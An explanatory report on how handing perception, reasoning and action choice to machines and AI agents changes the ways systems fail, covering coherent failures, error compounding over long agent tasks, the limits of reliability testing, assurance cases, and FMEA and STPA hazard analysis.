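# How handing perception, reasoning and choice of action to machines changes the ways a system can fail

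## What is handed over, and what a failure surface is

*Delegation* means giving a machine some of the thinking that a person used to do, such as working out what is in front of a vehicle, judging what that implies and choosing how to respond. It removes some failures, since software does not get tired or distracted. It can also introduce failures that a person doing the same task would not have produced, and engineers have to know about these before they can test for them.

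In June 2018, Sparrow, Tate and three colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) wrote in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that shifting cognitive tasks from humans to machines increases a system's "failure surface" in ways that are "not yet well-understood". IDA is a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centres in the United States. The Pentagon office in charge of developmental testing, which takes place while a system's makers can still change its design, commissioned the work because it wanted methods for assessing how well autonomous systems make decisions.

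The claim takes up one sentence of the executive summary. The authors put "failure surface" in quotation marks and gave three examples instead of a definition. They did not count failures before and after delegation. The claim is an expert judgement, and most of the paper is about how to test such systems, not whether that judgement is right.

### Three consequences

Armies prevent many failures through training and common sense, so nobody has to test for them. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a rifle. To certify a rifle as safe, testers check that it will not explode in the user's face, will not cause burns in normal operation and will fire only where it points. They do not check whether someone might fire it at friendly troops or wedge it into the hinge of a troop transport, because the army deals with those risks by screening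 and training its soldiers. If a machine replaces the soldier, the designer and the tester become responsible for those risks. They may have to produce convincing evidence that the machine will not shoot a civilian, which nobody attempts to demonstrate about an infantryman. Such evidence would be hard to produce, because a marksman can show that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it, but no single trial can show that something will never happen.

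Common sense is also difficult to replace because people hardly notice when they use it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that plans for military systems traditionally leave many assumptions unstated, because human operators can infer them. In one of its examples, a robot arm has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. An engineer might require that the arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool". The two requirements conflict, since a tool is an object, but a human worker would understand that the tool is an exception. If the engineer instead lists the objects that the arm must avoid, the list will leave out whatever enters the workspace later.

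The next example in the IDA paper is machines that share both design and training. They are likely to have identical failure modes, so there could be *coherent failures*, in which the same thing goes wrong across a whole force, perhaps at the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that an army owns 1,000 machines, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the army should expect about one a year. If instead all the machines share a single flaw, and the condition that triggers it reaches all of them together once in 1,000 years, the long-run average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 machines fail at once.

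Sparrow and colleagues write that in "certain circumstances" machine decisions may also be too fast or too remote for adequate human oversight. Elsewhere in the paper they mention systems that defend against cyberattacks, which may have to adapt faster than human command and control can manage. Distance is the problem for a vehicle deep under water, where radio hardly reaches. Speed and distance take away a person's chance to stop a bad choice, though they do not themselves make the machine choose badly.

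### From a threshold to a world model

To describe what a machine takes over, Tate and Sparrow of IDA adapted the American colonel John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which described how people act in complex surroundings. They name three capabilities. *Perception* is collecting data about the environment and making sense of it. *Reasoning* is extrapolating from what is perceived to events, intentions and things out of view. *Selection*, or action selection, is identifying the available courses of action and choosing one.

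Sparrow and colleagues avoid the word "decide" for the last stage because a machine has to make decisions at every stage. A person who looks across the street simply sees a brown dog, but engineers must design each step a machine takes from a sensor's raw voltages to the conclusion that a dog is about 12 metres away at a certain bearing. Each step can go wrong, and an error in perception affects everything after it. Sparrow and colleagues admit in a footnote that the three stages are a simplification, since they are not clearly separate in some AI systems and often not in people.

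Their comparison of two kinds of car shows what difference the stages make. Anti-lock brakes already make a decision without the driver. In the authors' simplified account, perception is reading one easily understood sensor, reasoning is comparing that reading with a threshold, and selection is choosing whether to pump the brakes.

Machines at the other end take in many kinds of data and build a *world model*, an internal record of their surroundings and their own state. A car of this kind works out possible manoeuvres from its world model, rather than picking from a fixed list of responses, and selects one in view of the road, the other traffic and its own condition. The world model adds new ways to fail, because it can be false or can leave out something that matters. The authors return to braking for an example of an omission, in which a car judges its grip from the drive wheels alone.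 Even if every entry in its world model were true, the car could brake badly on ice because the model has no place for the temperature or the recent weather.

According to the paper, anti-lock brakes need no new kind of test because they involve so few quantities. A tester can run the sensor through its range, look at what happens on either side of the threshold and be reasonably sure of having seen everything the system does. The paper puts smart cruise control and hands-free parking in the same group, along with other systems that combine information from a small number of sensors. Anti-lock brakes can still fail, but testers already know how to find the failures. As manufacturers add sensors and let software steer, accelerate and brake together, the combinations multiply until nobody can test them all. The difference between the two kinds of car is therefore one of degree, and a series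 of modest upgrades can move a car from one group to the other.

### How much of each stage

A designer need not hand over all three stages, or hand them over to the same extent. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning, for example, acquires and analyses information by itself but leaves the braking to the driver.

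*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) sets out in full a well-known ten-level scale of how much is handed over to the computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has only a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. From level 5 to level 7, the computer may make the same wrong choice, but the human has less and less chance to prevent it.

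Critics have objected that such scales divide tasks between human and computer and leave little room for the two to work together. Cummings reports the objection and grants that the levels are imperfect, but she values them as a language in which engineers can discuss competing designs. The critics have a point about failures. Sparrow and colleagues describe a case in which a human and a machine face a problem with several good solutions. The human pursues one and the machine another, and the mission fails although either plan would have worked. A designer could not have foreseen this failure from any level on the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the changed activity can also go wrong.

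### Failure modes, failure surfaces and attack surfaces

A *failure mode* is one distinct way in which a system fails to do what people want from it, which may differ from what its specification requires. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a later IDA paper, describes what people usually want. When used correctly, the system should dependably do its job well and dependably avoid doing undesirable things. It should also be a system that the people who work with it will dependably use correctly. A car that needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom does not meet the last requirement, even if all its software runs as designed.

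Some failure modes stay in a system because removing one makes another worse. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that looks for slow-moving targets. Wind can set off false alarms even when the radar works correctly. The designer can raise the detection threshold, but then the radar will miss more real targets. Someone has to choose which mix of the two errors to accept.

A system's *failure surface* is the set of all its failure modes and the conditions that trigger each one. It resembles the *attack surface* in computer security, which is the set of points where an adversary can act on a system. The two overlap when an adversary causes the failure, for example by blinding a car's camera with a laser. Only the failure surface includes failures that nobody intended, such as the low evening sun blinding the same camera.

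Under these definitions, the IDA sentence contains two claims, that delegation enlarges the failure surface and that nobody yet understands well how. The second has better support. Tate compared the state of machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. In 2025 the Department of Defense still warned that AI components whose workings testers cannot inspect perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. Cockburn (2025), writing for systems engineers, named a lack of understanding of AI failure modes as an obstacle to using AI in high-stakes autonomous systems. But none of these statements shows that the failure surface has grown, because a poorly understood surface can still be small.

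### Four ways to grow

It is also unclear what "increases" means when applied to a failure surface, so it helps to distinguish four senses. This division is the report's own and does not appear in the works above.

- **Kinds:** the system has more failure modes. The human and the machine that follow two different good plans are an example, because a person working alone cannot fail in that way.
- **Triggers:** more conditions set off a failure. The robot arm with its list of objects to avoid can hit anything that is not on the list.
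- **Reach:** each failure does more harm, as when one flaw stops a thousand machines at once.
- **Recoverability:** people have less chance to catch a failure or undo it. Here the surface grows as the chance shrinks, for instance when a designer moves from level 5 to level 7.

A simple formula shows how the four relate to the harm that a system does. Number the failure modes 1, 2, 3 and so on. For mode *i*, let *f* be how often it occurs, *h* the harm it does if nobody intervenes, and *c* the chance that someone catches it in time. If catching it prevents all the harm, the expected harm is

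H = Σ fᵢ × hᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

New kinds of failure add terms to the sum. New triggers raise *f*, greater reach raises *h*, and a loss of recoverability lowers *c*. The overall failure rate is the sum of the *f* terms alone, so it can fall while the surface grows in any of these four ways.

Driverless trucks in mines are a small example. They shuttle between the same points day and night and in all weather, because darkness and rain do not hamper them as they do a human driver. According to Cummings, they follow the same tracks so predictably that they wear ruts into the road, which manned vehicles have trouble crossing. Programmers have to build some variation into the routes to prevent the ruts.

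She gives no incident figures, so suppose that a mine with human drivers has 40 incidents a year, 30 because a driver was tired or could not see and 10 because a truck broke down. After the change it has 20: 5 in which a truck's sensors miss an obstacle, 10 breakdowns as before, and 5 in which a manned vehicle gets stuck in a rut. The failure rate has halved, but the number of failure modes has risen from two to three. Anyone assessing the change needs both the incident count and the list of failure modes to see that there are 20 fewer incidents a year and that ruts are a new cause of them.

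No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory and expert hazard analysis address failures that could happen. Laboratory tests of machines and studies of their human supervisors cover failures that researchers can provoke and observe. Accident investigations and incident collections cover failures that have happened in use. Finding out whether failures have become rarer overall requires outcome statistics.

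## Theory: why more delegation should mean more ways to fail

Before engineers had many accidents to study, they had reasons to expect delegation to cause new failures. Their arguments are about the number of situations a machine can be in, the jobs people do without being told, the way parts interact, and the long chains of steps that AI systems now carry out alone. Good objections to each argument limit what it can support.

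### Counting the states

A system's *state space* is the set of all possible combinations of its inputs, memory contents, circumstances and actions. A device with ten yes/no inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 input combinations, and a tester can try every one. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten levels, has 10²⁰. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. Cameras make the numbers far larger. Even a picture of ten dots by ten, with each dot either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

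Sparrow and colleagues call this the "state-space explosion", but size alone would not make testing impossible. Pollsters can question a thousand or so people out of many millions because their margin of error depends on how many people they ask and hardly at all on the size of the population. Similarly, a tester could draw 3,000 situations at random from those a car will meet in use. If the car handled all of them, its failure rate would very probably be below one in 1,000, however many situations existed.

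The tester has to draw from the situations the car will meet in use, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that the distribution of those situations, or how often each combination will occur, is likely to be unknown even without an adversary. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 1,000 in snow and on one in 100,000 otherwise. If 1% of the test trips take place in snow, the testers will measure about 2 failures per 100,000 trips. If the buyers make 30% of their trips in snow, they will have about 31. Engineers call such a difference between test conditions and conditions of use a *distribution shift*. An adversary makes it worse by seeking out the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail, and a system that goes on learning after delivery can reach states that nobody foresaw.

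Testers of ordinary machines can also take the shortcut of trying a few settings and inferring what happens between them. According to Sparrow and colleagues, this can't guarantee adequate coverage for autonomous systems, because their responses to inputs are too complex and nonlinear. A small change in what the sensors pick up may produce a large change in what the machine does.

Most states are likely harmless and differ only in ways that do not matter. A car that stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will probably stop for one in a green coat. The number of states is therefore only an upper limit on the number of failures, which may be far smaller. Human drivers also face endless combinations of traffic, weather and light. An examiner can license them after one short drive because long experience with people justifies inferring that a driver who handles one situation well will handle similar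 ones well, but making the same inference about a machine requires separate evidence.

The state-space argument therefore supports IDA's claim that the failure surface is poorly understood more than its claim that the surface grows. It does suggest that the number of triggers grows, because a combination that means nothing to a person may cause a machine to fail. Sparrow and colleagues recommend that testers search the space for problem areas instead of sampling it evenly. Such a search can find failures, but finding none does not give a failure rate.

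### Work that no specification lists

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on self-driving car safety, points out that safety analysts assume a car has a driver who will control a malfunction. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, analysts rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could control it. If the power steering fails, for example, most drivers can turn the wheel harder and pull over, so analysts can accept a less dependable steering motor than they would if the driver could do nothing.

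If nobody is driving, nobody can make up for a failed steering motor by turning the wheel harder. The motor fails as often as before, but the chance of catching the failure (*c* in the formula for expected harm) drops unless the designers add something that does the driver's part. The same is true of every other malfunction that drivers used to handle, including those the designers never noticed because drivers handled them so well. This loss of recoverability can occur without any change in the parts themselves.

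Aviation depends on people in a similar way. Engineers currently deal with many safety concerns by having the automation hand control back to a pilot, according to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report by Honeywell and the research institute SRI for NASA. The researchers studied what would change if a machine took over part of the work of a two-pilot crew. They used the way two pilots share their work to write requirements for the machine, which covered monitoring the instruments, the aircraft and its surroundings; talking to the other pilot and air traffic control; looking things up; doing calculations; working through checklists; and steering on the ground.

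Their exercise shows that engineers can write down much of the unwritten work, but the list may be incomplete, and some of its entries are difficult to satisfy. Alves and colleagues warn that the machine and the remaining pilot may come to have different pictures of the aircraft's state, which matters most when one has to take over from the other.

In the 2013 essay *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, the human factors researchers Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues criticize the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. Someone who buys a household robot still has work to do, but that work becomes setting goals, watching progress and stepping in. Lisanne Bainbridge had described a related irony, that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate while giving them less practice at them.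 Comparing automation's promised benefits with experience, Bradshaw and colleagues write that it often creates new mental work at the wrong moments, and that a person who has not been involved in the task may lack the context to decide well.

They also cite the *law of stretched systems*, which David Woods, one of the four authors, had formulated with Erik Hollnagel. Under this law, people use any improvement in a system to work it harder. Suppose a haulage firm fits its trucks with sensors that halve the risk of an accident on each trip in fog, and then schedules three times as many of these trips. The firm would have 50% more accidents in fog. An engineer who compared the old and new trucks on the same trip would miss the increase.

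The essay is an argument from experience and includes no count of failures before and after automation. Its comparison of promise and reality comes from a 1997 handbook chapter, written well before machine learning was common in such systems. People can also make a system less safe, for example by being tired, drinking or reading messages while driving, and Alves and colleagues list removing human errors as a possible safety gain. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that errors belong to the whole system, and that new ones appear where people and machines fail to coordinate. Their argument is strong where people and machines share a task. It is weaker where a machine works with hardly anyone around, although even the driverless mining trucks made ruts that affected other people's vehicles.

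Taking a person out of a task removes some safeguards and some hazards. The argument gives good reason to expect new failure modes, but it does not show whether they outnumber the old ones or do more harm.

### Parts that work in systems that fail

Many accidents involve no broken part. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term *normal accidents* for accidents that are inherent in a system's structure, though not necessarily frequent. He thought them unavoidable where parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one place spreads before anyone can understand it. The engineer Nancy Leveson likewise holds that accidents can arise from unsafe interactions between parts that each meet their requirements, and she built a method of hazard analysis on that idea.

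Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these *system failures*, as opposed to component failures. Their examples range from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to the banking collapse of 2008. They add that such failures often happen because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, studying the mechanism and its users but overlooking the organisation and society around them. AI can make this mistake more likely, because a machine that uses ordinary language becomes involved in more of its surroundings than its designers may expect.

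Suppose a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag because its designers programmed it to stop for anything it cannot identify. The driver behind has kept a distance that is ample behind human drivers, who rarely stop for plastic bags. The two cars collide even though the driverless car met its specification and the driver did what usually works.

One reason delegation should add such cases is that the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 20 parts form 190. Groups of three increase faster still, from 120 to 1,140. A machine that perceives, reasons and chooses adds many parts to a system, and so do the arrangements for sharing work with people. Safety devices also add parts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but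 can fail in ways that designers have to consider.

Most possible pairs never interact, however, and engineers try to prevent interactions by separating the critical parts from the rest, keeping them small and building barriers that stop a fault from spreading. Delegation may even remove interactions, for instance when one program replaces two clerks who used to misread each other's forms. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on component failures in the rest of their work because they judge current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure on their own. Perrow's theory therefore gives a reason to look for failures caused by interactions between parts, but no way to work out how many there are.

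### A hundred steps in a row

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on files, accounts, devices or other people. Someone who directs this work step by step can check each result, while someone who delegates the whole job may see only the final result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody repairs errors, the probability that all *t* steps succeed is *p*ᵗ. With 100 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

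Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. The same arithmetic that makes long tasks likely to fail also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can make a much longer task feasible.

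Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful, and Sinha and colleagues tested the first. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named a word in each turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on.

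To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Errors were therefore not independent, because one made the next more likely, and larger models were no less affected. Because of this effect, the formula overestimated how well the simpler models would do. The effect soon disappeared in a newer type of model that reasons at length before it answers. One of these, GPT-5, carried out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

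Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, challenged the assumption that errors go uncorrected. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, a little over a million. Their system asks a language model for one move at a time, in separate calls, and repeats each request until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. It also discards badly formatted answers, because bad formatting often accompanies bad reasoning. It completed more than a million steps without an error.

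The mathematics of the voting explains how this is possible. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At *p* = 99% and a lead of three votes, each step has about a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle without error. With a lead of four, that chance rises to about 99%, because each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 100.

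This shows that long chains don't have to fail, at least under favourable conditions. Someone had already divided the puzzle into steps, and at each step the right answer was more likely than any wrong one. The votes also have to be reasonably independent. If the model makes the same mistake on every call, which is a small coherent failure, voting selects that mistake. Few office tasks divide into steps so neatly, although many give other feedback, such as a program that fails to run.

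### Whether the risk stays constant

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, provides evidence from more realistic tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the *time horizon*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human takes to complete tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model to explain METR's data, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment, after getting that far, the *hazard*. With a constant hazard, success declines like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability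 of success, so an agent with even odds on one day's work has a 25% chance on two days' work. Ord saw this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The model predicts that the 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, METR had measured 15 minutes against 59, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But across the models it tested, METR found 80% horizons that were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. Human performance also declined more slowly than the model predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above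 20%.

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, *k*, to describe how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1 and rises when *k* is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was below 1 for every model, with agents clustered around 0.6 and humans at 0.37. On this reading, an agent that has survived the beginning of a task is less likely to fail later.

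The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies that it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. Under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, those tasks would have to be less than 40 seconds long. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

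Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that nobody can tell from these curves whether the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent fails at a constant rate of 1% a minute on the easy ones and 10% a minute on the hard ones. In the first minute the combined failure rate is 5.5%. After half an hour most attempts at hard tasks have failed, so the remaining attempts are mainly at easy tasks, and the combined rate is about 1.5%. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

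Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task is only as hard as succeeding once at a task shorter than two hours. A researcher can therefore tell whether the hazard is rising, falling or constant by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two.

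Zhao applied the method to METR's public data and found no evidence that the hazard falls for any model. The results suggested a rising hazard for the five most capable models in METR's older release. In the newer release, the basic analysis gave the same result for nine of the ten most capable models, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed. The results also depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length. Zhao's work is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, which Zhao reports having checked.

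Even a firm result would have two possible explanations. Agents may accumulate errors as they work, or longer tasks may become harder for them faster than human working time suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths to separate the two explanations.

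Success rates fall as tasks get longer, as everyone in this debate agrees. It is still unclear why, and how steeply they fall in the range above 99% that matters for dangerous work. When METR's researchers read through failed runs, they noticed that agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, so a rate of decline measured on one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

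### How much testing would be enough

If theory cannot supply the failure rate, testers might simply measure it. For rare failures this takes a surprising amount of testing. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

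(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the calculation for driverless cars. In the United States there are a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Taking 10.9 deaths per billion miles, and 2.996 as the more exact value of "three", the distance is

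2.996 / (10.9 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 275 million miles

A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need about ten and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. After a software change, the earlier miles might no longer count as evidence.

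Showing that a car is much safer than a human driver takes longer still. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may insist on cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer, and demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would require 27.5 billion miles without a death. Testers can learn about minor collisions much sooner because they are far more common than deaths. But a car that rarely has minor collisions may still have a rare fault that kills.

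Aircraft would need an impractical amount of testing. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, which works out to about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a more lenient standard. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Reaching those odds for a billion hours would require testing one copy for around 115,000 years, or 1,000 copies for more than a century.

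In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA found that standard statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing to confirm failure probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, did not solve the problem. Running several separately written programs side by side did not solve it either, because the calculation then depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

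Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that dependability requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that they had been responding to a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour for some safety-critical systems.

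Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worried that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with the earlier results, which concern extreme reliability targets. Testing can establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 if the testers know the conditions of use and reproduce them faithfully.

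### Arguments that draw on more than tests

Regulators approve critical airliner software without 115,000 years of testing because they do not rely on tests alone. Engineers look for hazards, design them out, and check that the program does what the design requires without doing anything else that is dangerous. They set out this work in an *assurance case*, a structured argument from evidence to a claim such as "this system is safe enough for this use". Sparrow and colleagues also favour this approach for autonomous systems. They mention that the military already fields explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, which no test programme could confirm.

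Such work reduces the amount of testing needed because people know more about the system before testing starts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if experts are justifiably 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more, where testing alone would support only *n*. Testing before launch also needs to cover only the first period of operation. If a few copies will operate in the first year, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, and ten copies can complete them in about six weeks. The first year of operation then provides evidence for the second.

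Koopman has criticised this procedure when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there are good prior reasons for confidence. He also notes that the first users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk is acceptable if the evidence is sufficient at every stage.

Machine learning makes the prior confidence hard to obtain. Engineers can read a conventional program and explain why it works, but they develop a learned one by experiment on a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are largely opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the usual kind of assurance infeasible for learned components. They propose surrounding these components with *guards*, which are simpler components that engineers can fully understand and that intervene when a learned component is about to do something dangerous.

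A guard for a driverless car, however, has to know where the other vehicles are, which again requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different perception systems and limiting how much depends on each. This reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. The objection that assurance can draw on more than tests is therefore strongest for conventional software and weakest for learned perception, one of the tasks designers most want to delegate.

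### The size of the effect

All of these arguments would apply to a driverless car that kills ten times as many people per mile as human drivers and to one that kills a tenth as many. Counting states does not reveal how many are dangerous, and knowing that drivers rescue their cars from malfunctions does not reveal how often they do so. The formula for chains of steps gives a definite answer only after someone has measured the accuracy of the steps and the chance of repairing an error. The 275 million miles is only the amount of evidence to collect and does not predict what that evidence will show. The arguments do help engineers decide where to look for failures, even before a machine has run.

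## Expert analysis: listing the failures before they happen

To find failures before a machine runs, engineers carry out a *hazard analysis*, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. In one well-known method, failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each part of the system can fail. In another, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they ask when each command that controls the system would be dangerous, even if every part works.

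### Starting from the parts

For a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team divides a machine into parts, or a job into steps, and writes down what each one is for. Next to each entry, the team lists the ways it could fail to do that, the effects of each failure, the likely causes and any check that would catch it. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often they expect it to occur and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores to get a *risk priority number*:

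RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

They deal with the highest numbers first and score the system again after each change.

The scores are ranks rather than quantities, so their product does not measure expected harm, although it resembles one term of the formula for it, f × h × (1 − c). A failure with a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 4. A rare, fatal failure that people usually notice in time might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a common nuisance that scores 2 × 5 × 4. Careful teams therefore look at every failure with a very high severity, whatever its product.

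### Starting from the commands

STPA is the method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson built on her view of accidents. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to machines that learn by trial and error, gives five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which hazards could lead to them and where the system ends.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running one way and feedback the other.
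3. Go through each command and work out how it could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen.
5. Write safety requirements that would prevent it.

In this method, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). Analysts can therefore do the whole exercise without estimating any probabilities.

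At step 3, analysts look for four kinds of *unsafe control action*. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it for too long. The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time, such as braking.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with known errors still in it. Both lie in the software around the model, so an engineer who tested only the model would miss them.

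### Rebooking a cancelled clinic

An example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a consultant falls ill and a hospital cancels her clinic of 40 patients. A clerk used to find each patient a new appointment. Now an AI agent reads the patients' records, picks free slots, enters them in the booking system and messages the patients.

Those four steps might match the clerk's job description, but the clerk may also have done several things that nobody had asked for:

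- gave early slots to patients whose referral letters sounded urgent, even if nobody had ticked the "urgent" box;
- made sure that a blood test came before the appointment to discuss it;
- rang patients who never answered letters;
- told a nurse when someone on the phone sounded confused or much worse;
- asked a colleague when something looked odd, such as a third cancellation for the same patient.

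An FMEA of the agent's four steps might produce this table, with made-up scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | The agent misses the word "urgent" in a scanned letter | The patient waits for months | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Pick a slot | The agent picks a clinic for a different condition | The patient makes a useless journey | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
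| Enter the booking | The booking system is down | Bookings are an hour late | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Send the message | The message goes to an old phone number | The patient misses the appointment | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |

The order depends on guesses. If the team gave the old phone number an occurrence score of 6 instead of 5, its total would rise to 252 and it would move to the top.

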